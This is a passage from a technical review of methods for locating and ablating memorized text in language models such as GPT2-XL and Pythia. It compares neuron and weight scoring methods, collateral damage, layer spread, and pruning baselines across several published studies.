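| Hard Concrete, 0.1% | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
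| Hard Concrete, 0.5% | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷⁸ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹⁰ |
| Slimming, 0.1% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.12 | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Slimming, 0.5% | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶⁰ |

Hard Concrete erases more of the target than Integrated Gradients in every case, and Slimming does so in all but one. The higher p-values for GPT2-XL don't necessarily indicate a smaller advantage, since its test set has a fifth as many sequences.

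Chang and colleagues conclude that the injection and deletion tests rank the five methods in the same order, and that Hard Concrete does especially well. They also report that all the methods have difficulty erasing the target while keeping other memorized sequences. However, the ranking compares methods at the same budget, where a method can rank higher by being more destructive.

### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

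It is more useful to compare how much damage localization methods do to the rest of the model at the same amount of forgetting than at the same neuron budget. Someone who wants a model to forget an address wants it to lose as little else as possible, and hardly cares whether that takes 500 neurons or 2,500.

Chang and colleagues' two budgets happen to allow a rough version of this, because Hard Concrete at 0.1% and Integrated Gradients at 0.5% erase about the same amount of the target.

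| Model | Method and budget | Neurons removed | Loss on the target (points) | Loss on other memorized sequences (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | Hard Concrete, 0.5% | about 2,540 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Integrated Gradients, 0.5% | about 2,540 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Hard Concrete, 0.1% | about 510 | 29.2 | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Integrated Gradients, 0.5% | about 1,590 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
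| Pythia-2.8B | Hard Concrete, 0.1% | about 320 | 29.0 | 3.7 |

On Pythia-2.8B, Integrated Gradients erases slightly more of the target and does a little over half as much damage to the other sequences. This reverses the ranking at equal budgets.

On Pythia-6.9B the two methods nearly tie. Hard Concrete does 1.1 points less damage than Integrated Gradients but also erases 3.1 points less. When Hard Concrete removes 0.5% of neurons instead of 0.1%, forgetting roughly doubles and damage nearly quadruples, which suggests that damage grows about as the square of forgetting. If the same holds for Integrated Gradients, it would do about 4.0 points of damage when erasing 29.2 points, against Hard Concrete's 3.8, and about 15.6 when erasing 57.7 points, against Hard Concrete's 14.7. The two methods would then do nearly the same damage for the same amount of forgetting.

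That extrapolation rests on two data points from the other method, so it is only a plausibility check. But it shows that the headline figures of 57.7 and 32.3 are weak evidence of which method localizes better on this model.

Hard Concrete's one advantage in the table is that it reaches the same forgetting with a fifth of the neurons. It is clearly the better method for disrupting a sequence with as few neurons as possible, which fits its much higher recall in the injection test. However, removing a small set of neurons can still harm other sequences, and each neuron Hard Concrete selects seems to matter more to them, on average, than each one Integrated Gradients selects.

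A better design would vary the budget over many values and plot damage against forgetting for each method. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) did this in *Memorization Sinks*, using Chang and colleagues' code for Hard Concrete and Integrated Gradients. They trained a 344-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. The training set contained 20,000 stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times, so that the model memorized the repeated ones. In a second version, they attached a string of random tokens, called a canary, to each repeated story.

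Forgetting is the rise in loss on the repeated sequences, and damage is the rise in loss on stories the model had never seen. Integrated Gradients generally did less damage than Hard Concrete, which agrees with the comparison on Pythia-2.8B. Integrated Gradients removed the random canaries very effectively but had much more trouble with the natural stories. For both methods, removing natural stories did more damage than removing canaries.

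So the same method can seem precise or imprecise depending on the text being removed. A phone number or an identifier is more like a canary, while a poem is more like a story. Chang and colleagues' test sets contain mostly natural prose, so all their collateral damage figures may be worse than they would be for the private details that motivate this research.

Some features of the experiment limit how far its results generalize. Repeated stories made up almost 40% of the training sequences, far more repetition than real training data contains. Ghosal and colleagues also tuned Hard Concrete's settings to give the lowest loss on unseen stories after the ablation. This favours settings that do little damage, regardless of how much they erase, yet Hard Concrete still did more damage than Integrated Gradients. Ghosal and colleagues did not measure the effect on other memorized sequences, where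 Chang and colleagues found the most damage.

### Which sequences suffer together

An average over all other sequences doesn't show which ones lost accuracy. For GPT2-XL, whose test sequences fall into recognizable kinds of text, Chang and colleagues broke the average up into what they call a confusion matrix. Each row is a target whose neurons they removed, and each column is a sequence whose accuracy they then measured. The diagonal shows how much accuracy each target lost when its own neurons were removed, and the other entries show the unintended losses on other sequences. A perfect method would give large losses on the diagonal and none elsewhere.

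When Hard Concrete is used to remove 0.5% of neurons, the losses off the diagonal form blocks. Removing the neurons for one address also harms recall of others. Poems, Bible verses, lines from books and sayings of famous people form another group, in which removing the neurons for one text harms recall of the rest. Recall of the order of the zodiac signs and of the planets depends on some of the same neurons. The other methods produced similar patterns on a smaller selection of sequences.

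An average can almost hide these blocks. GPT2-XL's collection contains 7 items of contact information. Suppose all of them are in the test set, and removing one lowers each of the other six by 50 points and affects nothing else. The average damage over the 99 other sequences would then be 3.0 points, which looks like a mild side effect even though six other items were half forgotten. This would be a failure if the goal were to remove a single address by request, but welcome if the goal were to stop the model from reciting contact details.

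The planets and the zodiac are the least surprising pair, because both are short lists in a fixed order and a model may have a general mechanism for continuing a list it knows. Neurons in that mechanism would be needed to produce either list, even though they store nothing about either one.

### Imprecise methods or shared neurons

Chang and colleagues give two possible explanations for the blocks. The methods may be imprecise and select neurons that don't store the target. Or the model may use the same neurons for several related sequences, in which case even a perfect method would select them.

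The injection test suggests that the methods are imprecise, since most of the neurons that Hard Concrete selected at this budget were wrong. The methods' design also points to imprecision, because all five score a neuron only by what it does on the target sequence. A neuron that responds to all addresses and one that responds to a particular address are equally active, and possibly equally important, while the model recites that address, so the methods cannot tell them apart. This would also explain why different methods produce similar blocks, in which case their agreement is not evidence that the model shares neurons.

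To test this explanation, one could subtract from each neuron's score its average score on related sequences, rank the neurons again and repeat the ablation. If the blocks fade but the model still forgets the targets, it has neurons specific to the targets that the original methods missed. If the model also forgets less of the targets as the blocks fade, the neurons that mattered were the shared ones.

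The evidence for sharing comes mainly from later work. Eichin and colleagues ranked the weights of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model by how much each had contributed, during training, to lowering the loss on 64 memorized sequences. After they set the top 0.002% of weights (about 20,000) to zero, the model could reproduce almost none of the sequences, while its loss on unmemorized comparison texts changed by less than 0.1. They had to leave the input embeddings out of the ranking because those weights dominated it, and zeroing them damaged the model's general predictions as quickly as its memory.

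Sharing looks plausible if so few weights carry so many sequences, but 20,000 weights is still more than 300 for each of the 64 sequences, so the ranking may have merged 64 separate small stores into one list. Eichin and colleagues found that disabling a single early attention head stops most reproduction in the smaller Pythia models. This is better evidence of sharing, since one head can hardly be a collection of separate stores, but it concerns attention, and the five methods rank only feed-forward neurons.

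Eichin and colleagues also judged forgetting by strict extractability, which a single wrong token can end, but judged damage by the average loss on other texts, a much less sensitive measure. Measuring suffix accuracy on both the memorized sequences and the other texts would show whether the ablation removed the sequences or only caused a few wrong tokens.

Ghosal and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect sharing, at least between memorized text and general language ability. They analyze a two-layer linear network that must fit ordinary data and also memorize one repeated example. They assume that the network can either store the example in a separate direction that ordinary data never uses or spread it over directions the network already uses for ordinary data.

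From a suitable starting point, gradient descent in such a network ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Spreading a memorized example over several directions makes that sum smaller. Suppose memorizing the example takes a change of size 1. Putting the whole change into one new direction adds 1² = 1 to the sum. Splitting it evenly over four nearly empty directions adds 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, plus a small term for the overlap with what those directions already contain. The network therefore does not store the example in a direction of its own, and removing the example later disturbs directions used for other data.

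The proof assumes that the existing directions are nearly empty and that both solutions are available. It concerns directions in the weight space of a two-layer linear network, while the deletion test removes individual neurons from a transformer, which is nonlinear and deeper. The proof gives a reason why ordinary training might not keep memories apart, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in GPT2-XL.

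Their experiments have the same ambiguity as Chang and colleagues' blocks. Natural stories may be harder to remove cleanly because the model stores them in parts it needs for all stories, or because both localization methods are worse at finding the right neurons for natural text. Ghosal and colleagues prefer the first explanation, and add that the losses on repeated and unseen stories fell together during training. The two kinds of learning therefore happened at the same time, which is weak evidence that they happened in the same neurons.

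### Damage from neurons the model has come to rely on

In another experiment, Ghosal and colleagues found a cause of collateral damage that fits neither of Chang and colleagues' explanations. Before training, they divided each layer's feed-forward neurons into two groups. Repeated stories could update only the first group's weights, and all other stories could update only the second group's. Whatever the feed-forward blocks learned from the repeated stories therefore went into a known set of neurons, which learned nothing directly from other text.

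Removing the first group of neurons nevertheless raised the loss on unseen stories, and the increase grew as training went on. The second group had trained with the first group switched on and had adjusted to its outputs, which Ghosal and colleagues call co-adaptation. As a result, neurons can become necessary for ordinary text even if training on ordinary text never updated them.

Even if a method identifies exactly the neurons that hold a sequence, zeroing them in the deletion test could still impair the model's memory of other sequences, because the rest of the network depends on their output. This collateral damage therefore measures the effect of removing the neurons, and only indirectly whether the method chose the wrong ones. To grade localization by this damage, a tester needs to know how much removing the correct neurons would cause.

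An injection test could measure how much damage is unavoidable by storing several related texts in separate groups of neurons, then zeroing the true neurons for one text and checking the others. Any further damage from zeroing the neurons that a localization method names would count against the method. Nobody seems to have combined the injection and zeroing tests in this way.

Ghosal and colleagues' remedy is to change the training so that each repeated sequence has its own neurons, which are active only when the model trains on that sequence. The remaining neurons learn from all the data, and so learn to work without the reserved ones. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the reserved neurons closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories. A good part of the gap remained, so some memorization presumably ended up in the shared neurons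 despite this training.

For an operator with an ordinary model, the right decision depends on what causes the damage. If the localization methods are imprecise, a better method will eventually remove one address without affecting others. If the model shares neurons between addresses, or has come to depend on those neurons, zeroing alone can't do this however the neurons are ranked, and the operator has to choose between losing the whole group of addresses and retraining.

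### One layer or many

The deletion test removes an equal share of neurons from almost every layer. If each memorized sequence were stored in one layer, most of the removed neurons would come from the wrong layers. Chang and colleagues tested for this problem in GPT2-XL by comparing two ways of choosing the same number of neurons.

The experiment removed neurons in two ways. The first took the top 0.1% from each of 47 layers, about 6 neurons per layer and 300 in all. The second took the top 300 neurons from a single layer, or 4.7% of its 6,400, trying one layer after another. This was also done with about 1,500 neurons, the top 23.5% of the layer. The experiment used Integrated Gradients to select the neurons and was repeated with Zero-Out and Activations.

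Removing neurons across 47 layers erased far more of the target than removing the same number from one layer. With Zero-Out and Activations, too, removing 300 neurons across the model erased more of the target than removing 1,500 from any single layer, except the lowest ones. Removing neurons from the lowest layer erased much of the target, but also much of the other memorized sequences. Chang and colleagues infer that a memorized sequence is spread over many layers, with a few important neurons in each, and that the lowest layer holds general information that all sequences need.

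The three methods are the weakest of the five on GPT2-XL in the injection test, but failure to find the right neurons in the layer that stores the sequence is unlikely to explain the result. Even a random choice of 23.5% of a layer would include nearly a quarter of its important neurons on average, and a poor ranking matters much more when a method can select only 6 neurons per layer.

A more serious objection is that the experiment tests whether any one layer is necessary. When a middle layer loses a quarter of its neurons, the running state from the layers below still passes through, and the layers above may recover what is missing. Removing a few neurons from every layer leaves no intact layer to do this, and small errors can build up from one layer to the next. The experiment could therefore give the same results even if a sequence were stored mainly in one layer, with partial copies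 or substitutes elsewhere. The results do rule out the simpler possibility that a sequence is stored in only one layer and is forgotten when that layer is damaged.

Eichin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without removing anything, by analyzing Pythia's training updates layer by layer. Contributions to memorization came from all over the model rather than a single layer, but they were uneven. The memorized texts were most sensitive to weight changes in the lower layers, where a text's own training updates also agreed most closely with the weight changes that would lower its loss. Feed-forward blocks showed the strongest agreement of any layer type, about twice as strong for memorized texts as for the unmemorized comparison texts.

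This supports Chang and colleagues' decision to look at feed-forward neurons and to spread the removals over many layers. It gives less support to removing the same number from every layer, since some of the neurons taken from the top layers probably matter little. Taking more from the lower layers has a drawback too, because removing neurons there does the most general harm. A tester could try several ways of dividing the same total between lower and upper layers, but would have to compare them at equal forgetting, since removing more neurons from the lower layers will almost certainly erase more of everything.

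## Testing methods that score single weights

The five methods that Chang and colleagues compare rank neurons for one memorized sequence at a time. Other researchers rank individual weights, usually to find a single set that accounts for a collection of memorized sequences. Both differences affect what a deletion test can show.

### A smaller unit and a larger target

In Pythia-6.9B, a neuron's row of W and column of V together hold 8,192 weights, and removing the neuron disables all of them. Zeroing one entry of V only stops the neuron from writing to one coordinate of the running state, and zeroing one entry of W only slightly changes which inputs activate the neuron. If a neuron helps to reproduce several texts, removing some of its weights might erase one text without erasing the others. Weight methods can also score weights in the attention layers and the embeddings (the tables that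 turn tokens into vectors), which the five neuron methods don't cover.

But testing all 6.9 billion weights at Zero-Out's speed of about 17 removals per second would take roughly 13 years per sequence, so weight methods use gradients to estimate the effect of removing a weight, or train a mask. Neuron and weight budgets are also hard to compare. The 2,540 or so neurons that a 0.5% budget removes from Pythia-6.9B contain about 21 million weights, or 0.3% of the model.

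As with neurons, a mask trained to stop the model from reproducing a sequence may select weights that store nothing about it, and the risk grows when the mask covers billions of weights.

Chang and colleagues measured collateral damage on the memorized sequences they were not targeting at the time. Searching for one set of weights for a whole collection of sequences leaves none to measure this on unless the tester holds some back. Held-out sequences also help to interpret a success. If removing the weights found for 400 sequences also stops the model from reciting 100 held-out ones, those weights probably serve recitation in general. If the model can still recite the 100, the weights hold something specific to the 400.

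### Six ways to score a weight

Sakarvadia and colleagues compared the five neuron methods with six weight methods, five of which they introduced. Four of the six compute a score for each weight and remove the weights with the highest scores.

Greedy, which Maini and colleagues proposed in 2023, takes the gradient of a combined loss in which memorized sequences count negatively and ordinary ones positively. It removes the weight whose gradient is largest in magnitude, then recomputes the loss and gradient before removing the next.

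Durable adds up the gradients over all the memorized sequences and removes the weights with the largest totals in each layer, in a single step. Durable-agg does the same with one ranking for the whole model. Sakarvadia and colleagues speculate that memorized text sits in weights that ordinary text rarely updates, but neither score uses ordinary text, so the methods test only half of this idea. Gradients from different sequences can also cancel, so a weight that strongly affects two sequences in opposite directions may score near zero.

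The size of a gradient is also a poor estimate of how much the loss changes when a weight is set to zero. That change is roughly minus the weight times its gradient. Removing a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.02 raises the loss by about 0.01, while removing a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of −0.4 raises it by about 0.004. Ranking by gradient size puts the second weight far ahead, even though removing it raises the loss less.

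Second-Order Unlearning does take the weight's size into account. It scores each weight by dividing its square by twice the matching diagonal entry of an approximate inverse of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the loss curves around the current weights. Pruning methods use this formula to estimate how much the loss would rise without the weight, and remove the weights with the lowest scores. Second-Order Unlearning computes the scores on memorized sequences and removes the weights with the highest scores. The memory it needs grows with the square of the number of weights, so it cannot run on models with billions of weights.

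Subnet trains a mask, starting with a random score for every weight. At each step, it switches off the K weights with the largest scores in each layer, then adjusts the scores to raise the loss on the memorized sequences. Switching a weight off is a yes-or-no choice without a useful gradient, so Subnet uses a straight-through estimator, which applies the hard choice when running the model but computes gradients as if the choice were smooth.

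BalancedSubnet adds ordinary text to this objective. It looks for the mask that minimizes

c · (loss on ordinary text) − (1 − c) · (loss on memorized text)

where the loss weight c is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The ratio c/(1 − c) works as an exchange rate. At c = 0.5, the mask accepts one unit of harm to ordinary text if the loss on memorized text rises by more than one unit. At c = 0.7 it must rise by more than 2.3 units, and at c = 0.9 by more than nine. A weight that both kinds of text need equally is therefore never worth removing at 0.7 or 0.9.

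The second term has no limit, because the loss on a forgotten text can keep rising. At c = 0.5, raising that loss from 5 to 10 would offset almost five units of harm to ordinary text, even if the model had stopped reproducing the sequence long before. *Controllable Memorization in LLMs via Weight Pruning* (Ni, Wang et al., 2025) avoids subtracting the memorization loss for this reason. BalancedSubnet instead relies on a short training run and on choosing the best of many runs.

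### Results on the TinyMem models

Sakarvadia and colleagues built small models called TinyMem so training and testing would take little compute. Some learn number sequences, such as those made by adding 7 repeatedly or multiplying by 7, and have between 418,000 and 3.2 million parameters. The others learn from Wikipedia text and have up to 9.6 million parameters.

The training data contains two kinds of unwanted material. A noise sequence is an ordinary sequence with some tokens altered, so that 7, 14, 21, 28 might become 7, 14, 21, 27. The model has memorized it if, given the first 50 tokens of the clean version, it outputs the next 50 tokens of the altered one exactly. A backdoor is a trigger after which every remaining token in the sequence is the same. The model learns a rule that also works on triggered sequences it wasn't trained on, so a backdoor isn't a memorized sequence in the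 usual sense.

The table shows results for the four-layer models, averaged over three random seeds, and lists the five neuron methods first. For the number models, the left figure in each cell is the percentage of unwanted sequences still reproduced, and the right figure is accuracy on clean sequences. For the Wikipedia models, the right figure is perplexity, where lower is better. Times are for the number model with noise.

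| Method | Numbers, noise | Numbers, backdoor | Wikipedia, noise | Wikipedia, backdoor | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 34.7 / 97.0 | 99.5 / 97.0 | 13.1 / 56.9 | 100 / 63.2 | |
| Hard Concrete | 9.1 / 94.7 | 0.2 / 96.9 | 0 / 69.9 | 100 / 63.0 | 0.2 |
| Slimming | 3.0 / 90.3 | 25.3 / 96.0 | 0 / 62.1 | 100 / 63.0 | 1.5 |
| Activations | 0 / 87.4 | 0 / 96.4 | 0 / 58.9 | 100 / 63.2 | 0.3 |
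| Integrated Gradients | 0.6 / 87.7 | 0 / 95.5 | 0 / 64.5 | 100 / 63.1 | 5,552 |
| Zero-Out | 29.3 / 92.9 | 99.5 / 97.0 | 0 / 57.3 | 100 / 63.0 | 33 |
| Greedy | 6.0 / 95.9 | 98.6 / 96.7 | 0 / 70.9 | 95.1 / 105.2 | 17 |
| Second-Order Unlearning | 0.8 / 87.0 | 49.1 / 76.1 | 1.3 / 58.9 | 100 / 63.1 | 313 |
| Durable | 0.8 / 94.3 | 28.0 / 85.8 | 0.2 / 58.8 | 93.5 / 190.0 | 0.4 |
| Durable-agg | 1.0 / 94.3 | 24.7 / 86.2 | 0.4 / 71.5 | 100 / 612.5 | 0.3 |
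| Subnet | 0.8 / 92.8 | 1.1 / 61.6 | 0 / 60.4 | 96.8 / 109.8 | 0.2 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0.1 / 96.1 | 0 / 96.8 | 0 / 57.2 | 0 / 71.9 | 6 |

BalancedSubnet is the only method that works in all four settings. It is also the only one that removes the Wikipedia backdoor, though perplexity there rises by 14%. On the Wikipedia noise, every method reduces reproduction to nearly zero, and Zero-Out does barely more damage than BalancedSubnet. These noise results are weak evidence about localization, since one wrong token in 50 is enough to count as forgetting.

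The published entries for Slimming and Zero-Out on the Wikipedia backdoor are identical, including the running time of 58.24 seconds, so one of them is probably a copying error. Sakarvadia and colleagues also tried three regularizers during training, which were slow and mostly failed. They then tried three kinds of fine-tuning after training, which removed the unwanted material but took longer than BalancedSubnet whenever they preserved performance.

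### Results on Pythia

For Pythia, Sakarvadia and colleagues used the sequences that Chang and colleagues had released, but with a stricter definition of memorization: after a 32-token prefix, the model must write the next 40 tokens exactly. Only 53% of the sequences for the 2.8-billion-parameter model met this definition before any removal. The percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 505, the size of the released set, so BalancedSubnet cut the number of reproduced sequences from 270 to 46 in the smaller model and from 451 to 33 in the larger.

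Each cell in the table shows results for the 2.8-billion-parameter model on the left and the 6.9-billion-parameter model on the right. The last column is the percentage change in memorized sequences plus the percentage change in perplexity. For each method, Sakarvadia and colleagues chose the run with the lowest sum as the best.

| Method | Memorized left (%) | Perplexity | Seconds | Combined change |
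|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 53.5 / 89.3 | 22.0 / 19.5 | | |
| Hard Concrete | 8.7 / 13.7 | 31.8 / 27.0 | 18 / 58 | −39 / −46 |
| Slimming | 31.9 / 58.0 | 23.2 / 20.1 | 2 / 6 | −35 / −32 |
| Activations | 8.9 / 7.1 | 27.9 / 25.5 | 8 / 21 | −56 / −61 |
| Greedy | 4.4 / 1.4 | 32.4 / 34.6 | 7,546 / 36,314 | −45 / −21 |
| Durable | 6.9 / 6.1 | 35.5 / 33.1 | 5 / 10 | −26 / −23 |
| Durable-agg | 5.0 / 4.6 | 48.0 / 38.7 | 231 / 438 | +28 / +4 |
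| Subnet | 9.9 / 3.2 | 30.1 / 29.4 | 173 / 415 | −45 / −45 |
| BalancedSubnet | 9.1 / 6.5 | 23.0 / 22.7 | 89 / 233 | −78 / −76 |

The starting perplexities are about four times those that Chang and colleagues reported for the same models on random Pile text. Sakarvadia and colleagues may have averaged the perplexities of individual sequences, which gives a higher number than the exponential of the average loss. The perplexities in the table can therefore be reliably compared only with each other.

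On the smaller model, four methods leave between 8.7% and 9.9% of sequences memorized, so they can be compared at nearly equal forgetting. BalancedSubnet raises perplexity by 1.0, Activations by 5.9, Subnet by 8.1 and Hard Concrete by 9.8. On the larger model, BalancedSubnet still does the least damage among the methods that make the model forget most of the sequences, but it raises perplexity by 17%, which is hard to call close to the original.

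Sakarvadia and colleagues credit part of BalancedSubnet's success to scoring weights instead of neurons, because weight methods generally removed more of the memorized text. But weight methods usually did more damage too. Activations, a neuron method, has the second-best combined change on both models, behind BalancedSubnet. Subnet scores weights in the same way as BalancedSubnet and does worse than Activations, so BalancedSubnet's advantage comes mainly from including ordinary text in its objective. Greedy also includes ordinary text and still did badly, but it scores by gradient size and ran with only one setting on Pythia. A fairer comparison of weights and neurons would include a neuron mask trained with a penalty for harming ordinary text, like the one Chen and colleagues used to find privacy neurons.

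Two details of the experimental design favour BalancedSubnet. Its search covered 72 combinations of settings, against 18 for Hard Concrete and 5 for Activations, and Sakarvadia and colleagues picked the best run by the same two measures they report. They also don't describe any held-out memorized sequences for Pythia, so the masks may be fitted to these 505 texts in particular. They attribute some of the method's success to ranking weights across the whole model, but their pseudocode removes the top K weights in each layer, a discrepancy that matters for reproducing the method.

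BalancedSubnet and Subnet removed about 2–10% of Pythia's weights, while most of the other weight methods removed less than 0.01%. In the larger model, 2–10% is 138–690 million weights. Even if removing that many weights does little harm, the set is too large to locate 505 short passages precisely.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025) compared BalancedSubnet with a method that needs no list of memorized texts, using a newer model, OLMo-2 7B. For the second method, they used about 20 million tokens of training text to estimate how sharply the loss responds to changes in different directions of each feed-forward matrix's weight space. They kept the directions with the highest average response and removed the rest. A direction that only one memorized text relies on has little effect on other texts, so its average response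 is low.

The two methods suppressed BalancedSubnet's target sequences about equally well, but Merullo and colleagues' edit removed far more of the memorized text that neither method had been given. BalancedSubnet's weights therefore seem at least partly specific to its targets. A localization method should be specific, although this is a drawback for someone who wants a model to stop reciting altogether. Merullo and colleagues' edit also damaged arithmetic and factual recall, which suggests that the directions it removes do more than store verbatim text.

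### Scoring weights by what they did in training

A gradient in the finished model shows only how the loss would respond to a small change now. Eichin and colleagues instead scored each weight by how much its changes during training had lowered the loss on a memorized sequence. For one training step, the change in the loss on a sequence x is exactly

ℓ(after) − ℓ(before) = −(Φ₁u₁ + Φ₂u₂ + … + Φ_D u_D)

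Here u_i is the amount the step subtracts from weight i, and Φ_i is the gradient of the loss on x with respect to that weight, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. Averaging along this line makes the equation exact. If a step lowers a weight by 0.001 and its average gradient is 0.5, the weight accounts for a fall of 0.0005 in the loss.

The update is a sum of parts, one for each text in the batch plus parts for momentum and weight decay. Eichin and colleagues scored a weight using only the part that came from the memorized sequence. They could not search the whole training run for each sequence's appearances, so they inserted the sequences into a batch of 2 million tokens at each saved checkpoint and simulated one update. They added up each weight's scores over 64 memorized sequences and all checkpoints up to a chosen step. They then set the highest-scoring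 weights to zero in the final model and counted the sequences that were still 32-extractable.

Removing 0.02% of the eligible weights (about 200,000) in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model brought the count close to zero when the scores came from the first 2,000 training steps. With scores from later in training, removing 0.002% (about 20,000) was enough. These figures follow the appendix, which describes the reported values of 0.0002 and 0.00002 as fractions of the eligible weights. The main text labels the same values as percentages, which would make the smaller amount about 200 weights.

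The loss on comparison texts rose by less than 0.1 in the smaller ablations, which is at most a 10% rise in perplexity. Only the largest ablations broke the model. Greedy removed a similar share of weights (0.001%) from Pythia-6.9B and raised perplexity by 78%. One reason for the larger increase may be that Eichin and colleagues excluded the embeddings and normalization layers, while Greedy's pseudocode includes every parameter, but the models, texts and perplexity measures also differ.

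When the ranking included the embeddings, they filled most of the top places, and removing them harmed the model's performance on other text just as quickly. This happened because training changes the input embeddings more than any other part of the model, and a score that multiplies the size of an update by a gradient favours weights that changed a lot. So a weight can account for much of what a model learned about a sequence and still be a poor choice to remove, because removing it also harms performance on other text.

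Zeroing a weight also removes more than the change that the score concerns. A sequence may have moved the weight only from 0.020 to 0.021, but zeroing removes the entire 0.021. Subtracting the sequence's accumulated change would match the score more closely. Eichin and colleagues tried replacing each weight with the average of its group and got comparable results, but this also removes more than the sequence's contribution.

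With the embeddings excluded, most of the removed weights were in attention layers, even though feed-forward blocks showed the strongest agreement between a sequence's own updates and the changes that lower its loss. These results can both hold because the agreement measure adds up contributions from a whole layer, while the ranking picks out the largest single weights. A contribution spread thinly over many feed-forward weights would give a high total but few weights in the top 0.002%. Attention is still overrepresented among the removed weights, since it holds only about a third of the weights in each Pythia layer.

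### One attention head or many

Eichin and colleagues took the three attention layers whose updates agreed most across sequences and zeroed their heads one at a time. An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer, each of which draws on earlier tokens in its own pattern. Most heads made little difference. However, zeroing head 0 in the first layer of the 1-billion-parameter model left only 5 of 32 much-copied sequences and 1 of 32 rare ones extractable. Zeroing one head was also enough to disrupt extraction in the smaller Pythia models, but the same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

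The loss on comparison texts rose by about 0.25, which is a 28% rise in perplexity and much more damage than the 20,000 chosen weights caused. Eichin and colleagues suggest that the head is part of a mechanism the model forms early in training, perhaps related to copying from the context. The model would need such a general mechanism to recite a text, even if the head stored none of that text.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, found no such bottleneck in larger models. They trained an on-off gate for every attention head in GPT2-XL and the two larger Pythia models. The training used no memorized texts and closed as many gates as possible without worsening predictions on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In GPT2-XL, removing 729 of 1,200 heads reduced the number of 32-extractable sequences from 5,540 to 473 and slightly improved perplexity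 on WikiText, from 10.1 to 9.2. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 374 of 1,024 heads reduced the number of 32-extractable sequences from 20,000 to 3,500.

Removing the same number of random heads reduced memorization almost as much. It left 330 memorized sequences in GPT2-XL and 4,751 in Pythia-6.9B, but raised perplexity to 147 and 17, respectively. Removing almost any large set of heads seems to prevent exact reproduction, and the choice of heads mostly determines whether the model still works. Gates trained on a different benchmark closed a different set of heads and also reduced memorization, so Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorization is spread across the attention layers. They measured perplexity only on the benchmark that the gates had learned to preserve, so the effect on other text is unknown.

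Eichin and colleagues used only 32 sequences per class for their weight and head ablations, and they tested the ablations on the same 64 memorized sequences they used to compute the scores. Testing on held-out sequences would show whether the 20,000 weights belong to a shared mechanism or are specific to these texts. They ablated single weights in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Besides the missing optimizer state, they acknowledge that they don't know how the ablations affect the model's robustness or its other predictions.

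### Pruning 30% of the weights

Ni and colleagues trained a random on-off gate for each weight in the attention and feed-forward layers of three GPT-Neo and three Pythia models, until 30% of the weights were off. Their objective had terms for ordinary web text and the share of weights removed, and an optional term for memorized text. They trained on 14,000 memorized sequences from the Pile and held back 1,000 others for testing.

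To suppress memorization, they first improved the predictions on ordinary text in each iteration, then moved the loss on the memorized text towards a fixed target, such as 1.5 for Pythia-2.8B, rather than raising it without limit. To increase memorization, they lowered that loss. Their baselines were three standard pruning methods that don't take memorization into account. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, Wanda also considers how active each weight's input is, and SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes.

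The table shows the results for Pythia-2.8B with 30% of the weights removed. The last two columns are for the 1,000 held-out sequences.

| Method | Loss on WikiText | Tokens matched | Sequences reproduced exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 3.00 | 73.8% | 49.4% |
| Magnitude pruning | 3.30 | 16.9% | 2.6% |
| SparseGPT | 3.08 | 41.0% | 16.2% |
| Wanda | 3.06 | 48.3% | 21.5% |
| Trained gates, no memorization term | 3.14 | 10.2% | 0.3% |
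| Trained gates, suppressing | 3.14 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Trained gates, increasing | 3.05 | 71.4% | 51.0% |

These baselines are a control that Sakarvadia and colleagues' comparison lacks. Wanda removed 30% of the weights without using any information about memorized text, yet it more than halved exact reproduction and hardly changed the loss on WikiText. Removing up to 10% of the weights while keeping perplexity low is therefore not enough to show that a method found where the texts are stored. The method also needs to outperform ordinary pruning of the same share of weights.

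The suppression term adds little here because gates trained only on ordinary web text already reduced exact reproduction to 0.3%. Comparing the masks for suppressing and increasing memorization is more informative. Both keep 70% of the same model's weights and predict WikiText about equally well, but the model recites half of the held-out sequences with the mask for increasing memorization and none with the other. Since the gates never trained on those sequences, the choice of weights must affect recitation in general. Another possibility is that the mask for increasing memorization preserved whatever the model needs for the kinds of text in the Pile, including code and templates that it can partly guess. A set of similar Pile texts that the model had not memorized would have tested this.

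With gates trained to increase memorization, GPT-Neo-1.3B still reproduced 54% of the sequences exactly after half of its weights were removed, compared with 62% after a fifth were removed. But the claimed improvements in the GPT-Neo models' general ability are doubtful because the unpruned baselines look wrong. The smallest model has a perplexity of 1,365 on WikiText, and the largest does worse than the middle one.

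Ni and colleagues also found a limit to suppression. When they set the target for the memorization loss well above the model's loss on ordinary text, both losses moved towards the target. In a variant that rewarded a high memorization loss by minimizing its reciprocal, the smaller models kept their general ability, but Pythia-1.4B's loss on WikiText rose from 3.16 to 4.13 and the masks became unstable. They conclude that some weights in larger models serve both memorization and general prediction, so no choice of weights can fully separate the two. A failure of the training procedure could produce the same result, since optimizing one gate per weight is difficult and takes a lot of memory. With a gate for every weight, Pythia-6.9B would not fit on eight A100 graphics cards. Splitting the gates into smaller matrices saved memory, but the pruned models performed worse.

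## Why the methods disagree

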